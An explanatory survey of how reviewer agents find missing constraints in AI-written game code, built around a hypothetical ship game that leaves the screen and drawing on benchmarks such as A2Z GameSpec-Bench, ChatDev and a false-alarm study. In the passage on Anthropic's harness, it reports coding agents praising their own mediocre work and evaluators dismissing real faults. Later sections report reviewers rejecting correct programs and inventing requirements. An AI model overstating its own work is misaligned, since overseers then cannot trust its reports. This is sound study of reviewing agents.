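*Facilitating Game Development From Requirements to Code with LLMs*, a University of Waterloo master's thesis (El Shatshat, 2026), describes using a customized version of ChatGPT to build a two-dimensional action game from a requirements document. The model read the document, derived detailed requirements for one feature at a time, proposed a design and wrote code. El Shatshat reviewed each step, so the project may not show whether a model can do this alone. The game took about 350 hours to build over four months and has 3,852 lines of code.

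El Shatshat built up the requirements document himself over a two-year degree and wrote most of it shortly before development began. His research questions are whether the method makes game development easier, what its strengths and weaknesses are, how it affects software development, and whether requirements alone are enough to get working code. None of them is about how many missing constraints a model can list.

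The model added some features to its list that weren't in his document, and he corrected the list by prompting the model directly. He doesn't count how many of the additions were useful, so they aren't evidence that the model could find the important gaps.

The game also needed a boundary rule. The model supplied code to move the character sideways and make it jump, and El Shatshat then added collision detection to keep the character within the game area. It isn't clear whether the model would have added this check if left to finish the controls alone.

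He discovered other requirements only when he played the game. He added a double jump because a single jump felt too restrictive. Having one spell at a time also limited the player too much, so he had the model add a way to switch between three. Both were matters of taste that would have been hard to settle in the document, even though he had prepared it so thoroughly.

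## How does a reviewer agent find a constraint that nobody wrote down?

A reviewer agent can find an unwritten constraint by working backwards from the finished program. The request for the ship game doesn't mention the edge of the screen, but the program contains a variable x, a line that changes it and no line that limits it. A reviewer that checks whether each changing variable has a limit will find x even without considering the edge beforehand. The review below is a constructed example because there seems to be no published record of a reviewer agent catching a missing screen boundary.

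### A review of the ship game

The reviewer has the one-sentence request and the code, and it can run the game. In pseudocode, its work looks like this:

```
goal   = what the player should be able to do      # steer the ship, so also see it
values = everything that a key press can change    # x

for each value in values:
    needed = the range in which the goal holds     # part of the ship is on the canvas
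    limit  = the range that the code enforces      # none
    if limit is missing or wider than needed:
        hold the key that changes the value for 120 frames
        while the value ends up outside needed:
            report the keys, the result and the open choice
            the coding agent repairs the program
            hold the same key for 120 frames again
```

The reviewer has to get the goal from the request, because the code shows only what the program does. At least part of the ship is on the canvas while x is between −40 and 800, but nothing in the program keeps x in that range. That alone doesn't prove a fault, because the view might scroll, so the reviewer also has to check how the program draws the ship.

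Running the game settles the question. The ship starts at x = 380, and 120 frames at 5 pixels each add 600, so x reaches 980 on a canvas 800 pixels wide. The ship is 180 pixels past the border and the canvas is empty. Any run of at least 84 frames would show this, but a tester who tapped the key a few times would see a game that works. The reviewer can then write a report such as this:

> Holding the right arrow key for 120 frames from the start moves the ship to x = 980. The canvas is 800 pixels wide, so the player can't see the ship. No code limits x in either direction. The request doesn't specify a rule for the edge. Either stopping the ship at the edge or wrapping it to the opposite side would solve the problem.

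The coding agent can use this report to repeat the run and see which part is a fault and which is a choice. It can then ask the user about the choice, or pick a rule and say so.

If the coding agent clamps x, the second run ends at x = 760. If it wraps the ship around, the ship jumps to the left side in frame 85 and the run ends at x = 135. Both repairs are correct, so the reviewer should check that the ship is in view, not that x has a particular value.

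The second run should also include the left key. Suppose the coding agent limits only where it draws the ship, while x keeps growing. After 120 frames the picture looks right, with the ship resting against the border, but x is still 980. When the player then presses the left key, the ship doesn't move for 44 frames, or about 0.7 seconds. A reviewer that looked only at the final picture would approve this repair.

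### The nearest published case

*Cookie-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generated web pages, describes a similar discovery in a platform game. An agent played for 27 steps, repeatedly pressing the right arrow and the space bar to jump the first gap, but never reached the other side. A separate verifier examined the video and the log of key presses, and reported that the character couldn't jump far enough to clear the gap. It also found that the instructions on the title screen overlapped the character.

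Few users would think to write that the first gap in a platform game must be narrow enough to jump. If a playing agent falls into the gap, that is weaker evidence of a fault than in the ship game, where the agent only had to hold one arrow key. Jumping takes skill, and an unskilled player also falls into gaps that are narrow enough. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform game in which the playing agent couldn't tell whether the timing was too strict or its own reactions were too slow. A reviewer with access to the code could settle such a case by arithmetic. For example, a character that moves 4 pixels a frame and stays in the air for 40 frames travels 160 pixels, so it can't clear a gap of 200 pixels.

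### Why a second pass can see more

The coding agent and the reviewer work on different questions. The coding agent has to work out how the arrow keys move the ship, and x = x + 5 is a complete answer. When the reviewer looks for ways the player could lose the ship, that line is the likely cause because it puts no limit on x.

The reviewer also starts from a finished program, so it can go through the short list of values that the keys can change. Before the code exists, there is no such list, and the edge of the screen is one of countless things that might matter.

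It can also help to give the reviewer a fresh context, meaning that the text it works from leaves out the coding agent's plans and its reasons for thinking the work is done. Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, an account from Anthropic's Labs team, reports that agents tend to praise their own work even when a person would call it mediocre. A separate evaluator was still lenient, because it was also a language model judging a language model's output. But making it sceptical was much easier than making the coding agent critical of its own work.

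But a fresh context doesn't supply the missing requirement. *Agents of Discovery* (Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that analyse particle physics data. Their code reviewer remembers nothing from earlier reviews, but its job is to compare the code with the task description and the general requirements. A reviewer with those instructions could approve the original ship game, since the program does everything the description mentions.

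A running build shows things that are hard to see in code. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on building games in a real game engine, reports that many failures, such as a badly framed camera or unreadable text, become visible only when the game is on the screen. Across 140 tasks, the model Kimi looked at its rendered game 2,998 times, and it took screenshots in all but four tasks. Kimi was inspecting its own games, so a coding agent can get this benefit without a separate reviewer.

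### Why it may miss the same thing

If the same model writes and reviews the program, its review may rely on the kind of default that Richter and Papadakis saw repeated across attempts.

Play2Code, a system built by Huang and colleagues, illustrates how an omission can pass from one agent to another. One agent writes a browser game and another plays it. In the main experiments, both ran on the same model. The playtester can't see the code. It receives screenshots and a guide to the controls and goals, which the coding agent wrote. The playtester is instructed to verify the guide by playing, which should expose a wrong entry. But if the coding agent never considered a constraint, the guide won't mention it or prompt the playtester to test it.

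Some of the playtester's instructions would help with the ship. In games with a lot of movement, it must hold keys long enough to produce visible movement, and in platform games it must try at least two approaches before it reports that a level is blocked. But visible movement takes only a few frames, while leaving the canvas takes 84. The playtester also plays towards the game's stated objective, so it may finish a game without going near the border.

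Repeating the review doesn't necessarily help. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) warns that when a judge guides repeated revisions, the process can reinforce the judge's blind spots instead of revealing them. In the ship game, a reviewer that never holds the key finds nothing to report, so the loop ends after one round with the fault still there.

Using a different model for the review may help, because models focus on different things. When Huang and colleagues compared models as playtesters, GPT-5.4 reported mostly broken functions and unresponsive controls, while nearly half of Kimi K2.5's feedback was about appearance. Willison (2026) describes a security audit of Datasette, his open-source data tool, that used three models from two companies and found some very subtle bugs. For most of the bugs, one developer wrote a test that showed the problem and another wrote the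 fix, so two people and several models examined each one. But different models can also share a default, as with the rate limiters that accepted a negative cost.

Going through a list of values makes the review depend less on which constraints the model happens to recall. If the reviewer sees that a key press changes x, it can check how far x can go without first having to recall that screens have edges.

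#### Instructions that exclude the finding

Designers also limit what a reviewer may report, so that it doesn't ask for endless additions. The verifier in *RSIGame* (2026), a system in which agents repeatedly improve games, compares frames from before and after scripted key presses. Its instructions are to report anything plainly wrong to a player, such as a frozen screen or a key that never changes the picture, but not to treat the absence of a feature the game never had as a defect.

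The ship game could be classified either way. The game never had a boundary rule, so the verifier might treat the rule as a missing feature. But once the ship is out of view, holding the right key no longer changes the picture, so the verifier might report a dead control. That report would lead to a repair, but it would give the wrong cause, since the key still works and x is still rising. If the script ends before the ship reaches the border, the problem never appears, and the verifier may answer "unclear".

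### What each kind of check can see

Many systems first run automatic checks that require no judgement from a model. *CreativeGame* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that generates browser games and improves them over several versions. The system has a validator because some programs look correct but don't run, such as those that define a game loop and never start it.

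The validator begins with a scan of the code that takes less than 10 milliseconds. Ma and colleagues give the number of checks as nine and name eight:

- the brackets balance
- the program starts its game loop
- the loop calls itself again for the next frame
- the program has access to the canvas
- it listens for input
- it sets itself up when the page loads
- it draws something
- it updates its state

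Each error lowers the game's score by 0.20 and each warning by 0.05. If browser automation is available, the validator then opens the game, waits for the canvas to paint, sends some basic inputs and collects error messages. A game counts as playable if the canvas paints and there are no errors. If a game fails, a repair agent receives the errors and the validator tests the game again.

The original ship game could pass all of these checks. It has a loop, a canvas, a key listener, a line that updates x and code that draws the ship. Even if the basic inputs included holding the right arrow key for 120 frames, the game would still count as playable, because an empty canvas doesn't produce an error. The validator does its intended job of finding games that don't run. CreativeGame also has a language model evaluate each game afterwards, and that model might catch the missing rule.

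A reviewer can tell from the code that nothing limits x, but this gets harder as the program grows. In the student's spaceship game, the boundary rule was a single setting in the Phaser library, far from the line that moves the ship. A reviewer who overlooks such a setting will wrongly report that the limit is missing.

Someone playing the game sees that the ship has disappeared, but the value x = 980 never appears on the screen. The reviewer has to read it from the running program, and *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) describes agents that do this. An ordinary browser-testing tool sees a canvas as a single opaque rectangle, with no buttons or text fields to find. The agent therefore adds code to the page that can read and change the game's private variables, for example to skip ahead to a later wave of enemies.

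Some agents don't open the browser. In one attempt described in *CUA-SWE* (2026), Claude Fable 5 loaded the modules of the puzzle game *2048* into a test program and ran them there to check how the game restarts. The same approach would work for the ship if the test included the code that draws it.

Changing variables directly skips the moves a player would make. Suppose the game already clamps x after each move, and the reviewer sets x to 980 without pressing a key. The clamping line doesn't run without a move, so the ship stays out of view and the reviewer would report a situation that no player can reach.

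The reviewer's own code can also be wrong. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), an agent called Buddy wrote short programs to fight its battles. One kept attacking a dead enemy because it didn't remove defeated enemies from its list of targets. Buddy recovered by requesting the current state of the fight. A less careful tester might have reported that attacks don't work.

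For the original ship game, the checks compare as follows:

| Check | What it finds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scan of the code | nothing wrong | looks only for the usual parts of a game |
| Automatic browser run | nothing wrong | an empty canvas causes no error |
| Reading the code | no line limits x | the limit may be elsewhere, or the view may scroll |
| Playing from the screen | the ship disappears | the player must hold the key long enough |
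| Running the game through code | x = 980 after 120 frames | the number means little without the goal |

The last two are most useful combined with reading the code. Reading suggests which key to hold, and running the program shows whether the missing limit matters to the player.

### ChatDev, an early software company of agents

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) already had much of the current arrangement. It had language models play the staff of a software company, including a chief executive, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. The work went through design, coding and testing phases. In the coding phase, the models wrote the program and then completed unfinished parts. The testing phase included a code review, in which the reviewer read the program, and a system test, in which the tester ran it and passed on the error messages.

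Two agents handled each step in conversation. One gave instructions, and the other carried them out and could ask for details before answering. A step ended after 10 rounds, or earlier if two successive revisions left the code unchanged. All the agents used ChatGPT-3.5.

Reviewers and programmers most often discussed methods that the program named but didn't implement (34.85% of discussions). Reviewers also pointed out missing imports, unused classes, rare exceptions and possible endless loops. In the system test, the most frequent error was a missing module (45.76%).

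These faults leave visible signs, since an unimplemented method has a name and an empty body, and a missing module stops the program with an error. A missing boundary rule leaves no such sign, so the tester would have had no error message to pass on. The reviewer read the code, so it could still have found the missing rule by asking what limits x.

#### What the scores measured

Qian and colleagues evaluated the programs on three measures. Completeness is the share of programs without placeholder code, executability is the share that compile and run, and consistency is how closely the program matches the request. They multiplied the three to get a quality score. ChatDev scored 0.3953, against 0.1523 for MetaGPT, another team of agents, and 0.1419 for the single agent GPT-Engineer. Human judges preferred ChatDev's programs in about nine out of ten comparisons with each of the other two systems.

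The researchers also stopped the process after each step to see what the step contributed:

| Last step | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 0.4100 | 0.7700 | 0.7958 | 0.2512 |
| Completing the code | 0.6250 | 0.7400 | 0.7978 | 0.3690 |
| Code review | 0.5750 | 0.8100 | 0.7980 | 0.3717 |
| System test | 0.5600 | 0.8800 | 0.8021 | 0.3953 |

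Most of the gain came from filling in unfinished code. The code review made more programs run but left more of them with placeholders, so it raised quality by less than 0.003. None of the three measures could detect a missing rule, so this result doesn't show that the reviewers overlooked any.

The original ship game has no placeholders and runs, so it would pass on completeness and executability. Consistency looks more promising, since it's supposed to measure how well a program fits its request. To calculate it, a model converts the request into a list of numbers u and the program, without its comments, into a list v. Such a list, called an embedding, represents the meaning of a text, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

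cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score is high if the program and the request are about the same thing. Adding the clamping line would change v slightly, but u comes from a request that doesn't mention the edge, so the change could just as easily move v away from u as toward it. The score therefore can't reveal that the program lacks a rule if the request omits it too.

The score also varied little between programs of very different quality, so it would not reveal one missing line. GPT-Engineer's programs ran 36% of the time and scored 0.7887 for consistency, while ChatDev's ran 88% of the time and scored 0.8021.

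#### Roles and vague requests

Telling an agent to be a reviewer seems to have mattered. When Qian and colleagues removed the role descriptions from all the agents, quality fell to 0.2212. With a role such as "careful reviewer for bug detection", the reviewer was more likely to find vulnerabilities, and without it the feedback was too general to lead to many changes. But we can't tell how much of the drop came from the reviewer, because the programmers also lost their roles and went back to writing programs without a graphical interface.

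The agents sometimes added features nobody had requested, such as a higher difficulty level in a game. But the paper also reports that vague instructions for a game of *Snake* produced only a basic version, and it recommends writing detailed requirements even when a team of agents does the work.

### Builders and reviewers in 2026

Later systems kept the division of labour but changed what the reviewer does. AgentMesh (Khanzadeh, 2025) still resembles ChatDev. One agent runs and repairs each piece of code, then a reviewer checks the whole program for problems and whether it meets the requirements. The reviewer's report goes mostly to people, so no automatic repair follows.

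In the system that Anthropic described in March 2026, a planner first expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. Before each block of work, the coding agent and the reviewer agree on what the result must do. The reviewer then clicks through the running application with the browser tool Playwright, checks the interface and the database, and fails the block if any score is below a threshold. Its findings go straight back to the coding agent.

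This gives the agents two chances to think of a missing constraint before the code is written. Given the request "Create a 2D retro game maker" and a short list of features, the planner specified 16 features, and the agreement for one block contained 27 criteria. Rajasekaran could move a character around a level in the finished program, but not in a version built by a single agent. The run cost over 20 times as much as the single agent's.

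The level also contained a wall that he couldn't jump past. Like keeping a ship in view, providing a way through the level is a requirement that's easy to take for granted, and the planner, coding agent and evaluator together failed to meet it. Rajasekaran found that early versions of the evaluator tested superficially and rarely tried edge cases. Some found a real problem but dismissed it as not serious enough to stop the work. He improved the evaluator by reading its logs and changing its instructions wherever he disagreed with its judgement, so part of what it later caught depended on his own judgement.

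In a later run with a newer model, the evaluator found that users of a music program couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. These findings were valuable, but the evaluator said the specification explicitly called for the program's core interactions. The faults were mainly failures to meet stated requirements, so finding them doesn't show that the evaluator could have found an unstated one. Rajasekaran considers an evaluator worth its cost only when the task is beyond what the coding model does reliably alone.

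*Harness Engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a larger project at OpenAI, in which agents wrote a product of more than a million lines. Each agent reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents and revises the code until "all agent reviewers are satisfied". Several reviewers are more likely to catch a fault than one, but only if they check different things. In the ship game, for example, they will all miss the fault if none of them holds down the arrow key.

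A reviewer's task is easier when there is an older program to compare with. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to help move Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, to another programming language. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, he started with three of the 1,448 files and had Claude critique the result twice, both times in a separate session from the one that made the changes. If the new code lacked a limit that the old code enforced, a reviewer could find it by comparing the two. A new ship game has no earlier version, so the reviewer has to work out the limit from what the player is trying to do.

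## How well do reviewer agents catch omissions?

Reviewer agents catch many violations of written requirements, particularly when they run the program as well as read its code, but they also report faults in correct programs. To catch an omission, a reviewer must instead think of a constraint that nobody wrote down. The most thorough studies test reviewers on written requirements, so they don't measure how often reviewers catch gaps like the missing boundary in the ship game.

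### Checking games against design documents

*A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) had nine models build browser games from 100 design documents. Fifty describe small games and average about 14,000 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). The other 50 describe larger games and average about 26,000.

The researchers turned each document into a contract, a structured list of what the game must do. On average, a document specifies 69 outcomes and 32 invariants. Each rule in the contract consists of a trigger, the conditions under which it applies, and its effects. In *Chameleon Slide*, for example, the trigger is pressing a key from 1 to 4, the condition is that the chameleon is at rest, and the effect is that its body changes colour at once. The contract also links two rules if one changes a value that the other depends on.

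The models received the document but not the contract. The contract comes from the document, so the models still had every requirement, but they couldn't see how the judges had divided the document up.

Reviewer agents checked each game in three ways:

- For source inspection, an agent read the code, gave each rule a score from 0 to 1 and marked each invariant as kept or broken.
- For replay, a program fed the game a fixed series of key presses and clicks for each of about 20 situations, and a model judged frames from the recording.
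- For playtesting, an agent wrote a bot that chose its inputs according to what was happening in the game, and another agent judged the log.

A game's fidelity is the average of the three results:

fidelity = (source + replay + playtest) / 3

The source result is the average rule score multiplied by the share of invariants kept. A game with an average rule score of 0.9 that keeps 80% of its invariants gets 0.72. Rules that many others depend on count up to twice as much in the average.

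Bots reached few of the rules by playing the games normally. In the larger games, they could clearly judge only 8.2% of the rules this way. The agents therefore also put each game into the situation a rule needed and continued with ordinary inputs, which raised the figure to 68.3%. Rules that the bots couldn't confirm count as failures, so a fidelity of 77 doesn't mean that 23% of the requirements are missing.

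Some of the results were:

| Model | Fidelity, small games | Fidelity, large games | Compile and runtime checks passed, large games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.9 | 66.8 | 99.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.5 | 64.6 | 97.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.8 | 50.8 | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.9 | 45.6 | 100.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 51.4 | 27.5 | 86.0% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the best overall fidelity, 77.0, and passed 98.7% of the compile and runtime checks. Claude Opus 4.8's large games passed all of those checks, but their fidelity was only 45.6. A reviewer that checked only whether a game starts and runs would have approved nearly all of the games.

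#### Rules that pass on their own

In one of the small games, *traces_left*, the player places two sensors and then presses a button to run a signal past them. If a fault prevents the player from placing sensors, the button is unusable even if its code is correct.

In 100 games by GPT-5.6 Sol, Lee and colleagues found that source inspection passed 72.4% of the linked rules when each rule was considered alone and a score of at least 0.8 counted as a pass. The share fell to 22.7% when a rule counted only if every rule upstream of it also passed. Even short chains can produce such a drop. If each rule had an independent 72.4% chance of passing, a rule with four others upstream would count only about 20% of the time, since 0.724⁵ ≈ 0.20.

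The second figure is deliberately strict. A link means only that one rule might affect another, so a failure in the first rule doesn't prove that players can't reach the other.

The dependency links between rules also help a reviewer decide where to look. Among the rules that source inspection had scored, playtesting found 560 that were broken. Inspecting each rule on its own had given less than full marks to 398 of these (71.1%). Lee and colleagues then also flagged every rule that had full marks but depended directly on one that didn't. This caught another 51 broken rules and raised the catch rate to 80.2%, but it lengthened the list of suspects from 771 to 1,114. Playtesting confirmed a fault in only about one in seven of the added rules.

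Inspection caught 387 of 494 broken rules in the large games but only 11 of 66 in the small ones. The models made fewer mistakes in the small games, and the ones they did make may have been mostly hard to see in code.

### What reading the code misses

The card game *Siege Deck 2D* limits the size of the player's deck, and the design requires the game to remove a card when the player gains a reward. Source inspection gave the code full credit for this requirement, but in playtesting the game did not remove a card when the player gained the reward.

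In another game, *Strata Keepers*, entering a zone should use two workdays. The code that sets up the excavation reduces the remaining days from 20 to 18, and the code for the map then deducts two more. A careful reader can miss such a fault because each piece of code correctly deducts two days, even though the player loses four in total. In *Rainwright*, a preview must turn red while the player is trying to build something they can't afford, but the code checks this only when the player releases the button.

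Playtesting confirmed 76.8% of the rules that got full marks from source inspection, and found that 25.7% of the rules that scored zero worked. Source inspection therefore led to mistakes in both directions, although playtesting is also imperfect because language models wrote the bots and judged the logs.

A reviewer that runs a game can also miss an omission that careful reading reveals. In *Grand Atelier 2D*, the player submits collections of clothes, and a collection with low grades or an inconsistent style must fail and reduce reputation by 12 points. The program checks the grades and style, but it blocks the player from submitting a collection that falls short. No collection can fail, and the code for the failure and the penalty doesn't exist. A reviewer that scored requirements one by one saw the checks and gave full credit. It would have had to trace the rule from its condition to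 its effect to notice that the penalty was missing.

A reviewer who asked the same question about the ship game would find the missing boundary, but in *Grand Atelier 2D* the reviewer knew from the document that a penalty must exist.

### Do better findings lead to better games?

In a second experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol revised its 50 large games twice. One set of revisions used findings from source inspection, replay and playtesting, with each finding tied to a requirement in the contract. These games averaged 74.3 in fidelity, compared with 67.0 for the comparison group, so the detailed findings raised fidelity by 7.3 points, or 10.9%.

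Lee and colleagues call the comparison group "self-revision", but a separate agent reviewed those games too. It read the design document and the code, but did not have the contract, and reported what it found. The experiment therefore compares a well-equipped reviewer with a basic one, and the basic one seems to have been useful. GPT-5.6 Sol's large games had averaged 50.8 in the main benchmark, before any revision.

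In the game *Abyssal Chain*, for example, the hull must drop to 0 as soon as the oxygen runs out. The original version and the one revised after the basic review showed the correct screen for a drowned player but left the hull at 100. Only the version revised with the detailed findings changed the value.

The better-equipped reviewer based its findings on the same contracts that produced the final scores, so it reported on exactly the items that were later scored. A reviewer in ordinary use wouldn't have this advantage, and some of the 7.3 points may reflect it rather than a better game.

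### False alarms on correct code

A reviewer's catch rate means little without its false alarm rate, because a reviewer that reported a fault in every program would never miss one. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, measured false alarms by giving three models only correct programs. They used over 700 samples from three sets of Python problems. For each sample, the model read the task description and the program, then answered whether the program met the requirement.

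The researchers tried three prompts. The first asked for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for both, plus a corrected program if the answer was no. They then tried two remedies, neither of which asked for a correction. In one, the model listed the obligations in the description and checked the code against each. In the other, it summarized what the program should do and what the code does, then compared the two.

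These are the shares of correct programs that the models rejected on the two larger sets:

| Model and problem set | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Remedy: list obligations | Remedy: compare behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 47.6% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 28.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 36.3% | 61.8% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 40.9% | 43.3% | 47.0% | 32.3% | 26.2% |
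| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 33.5% | 35.1% | 38.5% | 30.9% | 37.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HumanEval | 22.0% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 17.1% | 22.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MBPP | 43.1% | 33.9% | 44.7% | 33.9% | 37.3% |

Asking for a fix made false alarms more common in all six rows, but the increase was large only for GPT-4o. Jin and Chen think that asking a model to explain and repair a program biases it toward finding something wrong. This matters for reviewer agents because they usually explain faults so that another agent can repair them.

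The remedies helped in most cases, but listing obligations made GPT-4o worse on MBPP, raising its false alarm rate from 36.3% to 51.7%. The prompt for this remedy includes an instruction to list edge cases, so when a description is short, the model may list obligations that the description doesn't contain. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

False alarms can outnumber real findings even at a moderate false-alarm rate if most programs are correct. Suppose a coding agent writes 100 programs, 80 of them correct, and the reviewer wrongly rejects 33% of the correct ones, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on HumanEval with the longest prompt. Even if the reviewer also catches all 20 faulty programs, about 26 of its 46 reports are false alarms.

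The study included no faulty programs, so it doesn't show how the remedies affect the catch rate. A model that approved everything would have scored perfectly. All three models are at least a year and a half old, and current ones may reject correct code less often.

### What happens when a reviewer invents requirements

If a coding agent acts on every report, a false alarm can turn a correct program into a wrong one. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT*, saw a similar effect without a separate reviewer. When they told ChatGPT to improve its own code up to ten times, the share of correct programs fell from 57.3% to 55.5% on HumanEval and from 52.2% to 45.7% on MBPP.

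The model tended to add code for edge cases, which sometimes helped. On a version of HumanEval with many more tests, including some for edge cases, the share of correct programs rose from 42.7% to 46.3%. In other cases, the model broke code that already handled edge cases correctly, for example by making the program stop with an error where the tests expected a result.

The researchers had the same trouble with a tester agent, whose mistakes mostly involved error handling. One version of its instructions forbids suggestions about error handling, which probably prevents some false alarms. But a similar ban could also stop a reviewer from reporting a constraint that really is missing.

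A reviewer that makes up its own list of requirements also checks different things each time. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge each of 100 unchanged games five times without a contract. The scores were stable, with a typical gap of 0.05 between a game's best and worst on a scale from 0 to 1. But for a typical game, only 35% of the requirements in one run matched a requirement in another, and only 9% appeared in all five. A coding agent could fix everything in the first report and then receive a second report on different requirements, which wouldn't show whether the fixes had worked.

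These lists were also incomplete. On the large designs, a run without a contract covered 62% of the rules that the researchers had collected from repeated readings of the same document, while a run that built a contract covered 80%. The scores also correlated only weakly with the share of invariants a game kept, at 0.16 for small games and 0.23 for large ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Keeping a ship between two edges is an invariant, so a good overall score from such a reviewer would be weak evidence that the ship stays there.

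In the ship game, an invented requirement might lead the coding agent to replace the working wrapping behavior with stopping, which nobody asked for. This mistake is easier to catch if the reviewer quotes the requirement behind each finding in its report, or states that there is none.

### A planner before or a tester after

Dong and colleagues also tested whether preventing mistakes works better than finding them afterwards. They used one copy of ChatGPT as an analyst to break the task into steps, a second as a coder to write the program, and a third as a tester to report problems for the coder to fix. The tester only simulated running the program, without executing it.

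The team ran each benchmark in two settings, one with the description alone and one that added the function's signature (its name and inputs) and examples of its use where the benchmark provides them. The shares of correct programs were:

| Team | HumanEval, with additions | HumanEval, description only | MBPP, with additions | MBPP, description only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 57.3% | 45.1% | 52.2% | 47.5% |
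| Analyst and coder | 73.5% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| Coder and tester | 60.3% | 56.8% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| All three | 74.4% | 63.5% | 68.2% | 55.5% |

The analyst helped much more than the tester on HumanEval with the additions, but the tester helped more on MBPP with plain descriptions. This reversal seems to depend on the information in the task rather than the benchmark, because the tester was also slightly ahead on HumanEval when the team had only the description.

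One possible reason is that an analyst with little information has to guess, and the coder then follows the guess. On MBPP with plain descriptions, adding the analyst to the coder and tester reduced the share of correct programs from 64.9% to 55.5%. Dong and colleagues observe that some MBPP tasks require unusual inputs or outputs that the description doesn't indicate. The analyst planned for the usual ones, which made the programs worse. They also suspect that some MBPP tasks were in ChatGPT's training data, which would favour a coder that worked directly from the description.

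Those unusual tasks also affect how to read the false-alarm study. If an MBPP description doesn't hint at what the tests expect, a model may have good reason to reject the official solution. Some of the rejections that Jin and Chen counted as errors may therefore be reactions to specification gaps.

ChatGPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. *ChatDev*, from the same year, used a similar division of labour.

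### Noticing a constraint that nobody wrote

*A2Z GameSpec-Bench* can't measure this task, because the contract has no rule for anything that the design document leaves out.

The researchers had also tried to remove such gaps from the documents. In 83 of them, the author agent wrote the game's behaviour as tables of situations and outcomes, with a last row for all the situations the other rows don't cover. For example, a table for the ship might have a row for each arrow key while x is between 0 and 760. The author agent would then have to fill in the last row with what happens at the edge of the screen, and a reviewer would notice an empty row much more easily than a situation the document never mentions.

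Other agents reviewed the documents before anyone built a game. In one batch of 13 documents, their reviews prompted 24 corrections, mostly to numbers or descriptions that contradicted another part of the same document. A reviewer can find a contradiction by comparing two statements, without having to think of a constraint unaided.

Dong and colleagues describe a case closer to the ship game, this time with GPT-4 in all three roles. They asked for a game in which the player guides a character past obstacles and falling bombs. GPT-4 working alone produced only a rough draft. The team's game moved each bomb back to the top when it reached the bottom of the screen, a boundary rule the request didn't mention. The analyst or the coder may have added that rule, so this single example doesn't show that the tester found anything missing.

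#### Reviewing without knowing the purpose

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that a reviewer can't see some faults unless it knows what the software is for. Its author had asked Claude Code for an app that tells him when to leave home for the bus. The agent chose the wrong stop, so the app perfectly predicted the wait for a bus going in the wrong direction. A reviewer with only the code could not have known where he wanted to go.

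The article attributes about half of all security defects to such faults, a figure taken from a 2006 book by Gary McGraw that divides security defects about equally between coding bugs and design flaws. The article supports this figure with tests of static analysers, programs that search code for known patterns. It reports that the best of them levelled off at detection rates of about 50% to 60%, and that a later study found that five such tools missed 22% of 815 vulnerable changes entirely.

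None of these figures measures AI reviewers. Unlike most pattern searches, a language model can often infer from a function's name that only an administrator should be able to use it. Design flaws also aren't the same as unwritten requirements, since a design can break a written rule. A reviewer does need to know a program's purpose, but "half" isn't an estimate of what an AI reviewer misses.

The fault also affects how much a reviewer can work out. A reviewer can infer from the request for the ship game that the player must see the ship, but can't tell from the bus app which way its owner wanted to travel.

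A requirement missing from the specification may still be written down somewhere else. In one article, a developer describes testing his open-source review tool on Gson, a Google library for reading JSON data. He has filed a provisional patent application for the tool, so he has an interest in its success. The tool drew requirements from old discussions among Gson's users, some from 2016, and found that the library accepted a repeated key if its first value was null, as in `{"a": null, "a": 1}`. It then wrote a test that failed and a fix that made it pass, and the project accepted the fix. This is good evidence that a reviewer can find a violation when the requirement is buried in old messages, but it doesn't show that a reviewer can catch a requirement nobody wrote down.

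#### Questions that the code can't answer

In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, Pandey, whose team works at Salesforce, gives a hypothetical example of an agent that misreads an ambiguous requirement, writes tests that match its mistake and gets the program through code review. A reviewer that compares the code with the agent's tests can miss the error because both follow the same misreading.

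The team responded by listing the open questions before writing any code and sorting them into two kinds. Agents look up whatever they can find in the existing project, such as whether a function already exists, and people decide questions that need a judgement about the product. For the ship game, an agent could check whether the project already has a setting that keeps objects on the screen, but a person would have to choose whether the ship stops at the edge or wraps around to the other side.

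Pandey reports a real case involving a small feature for an app designer. Users needed a control to disconnect a property from its data source. Agents answered every question except whether disconnecting should clear the whole value or keep any fixed part of it. The team chose to clear it, which contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, so the agents corrected the specification and the tests before continuing. Asking early exposed a wrong assumption that tests based on the draft would have repeated. The account comes from the company itself and has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many gaps the process missed.

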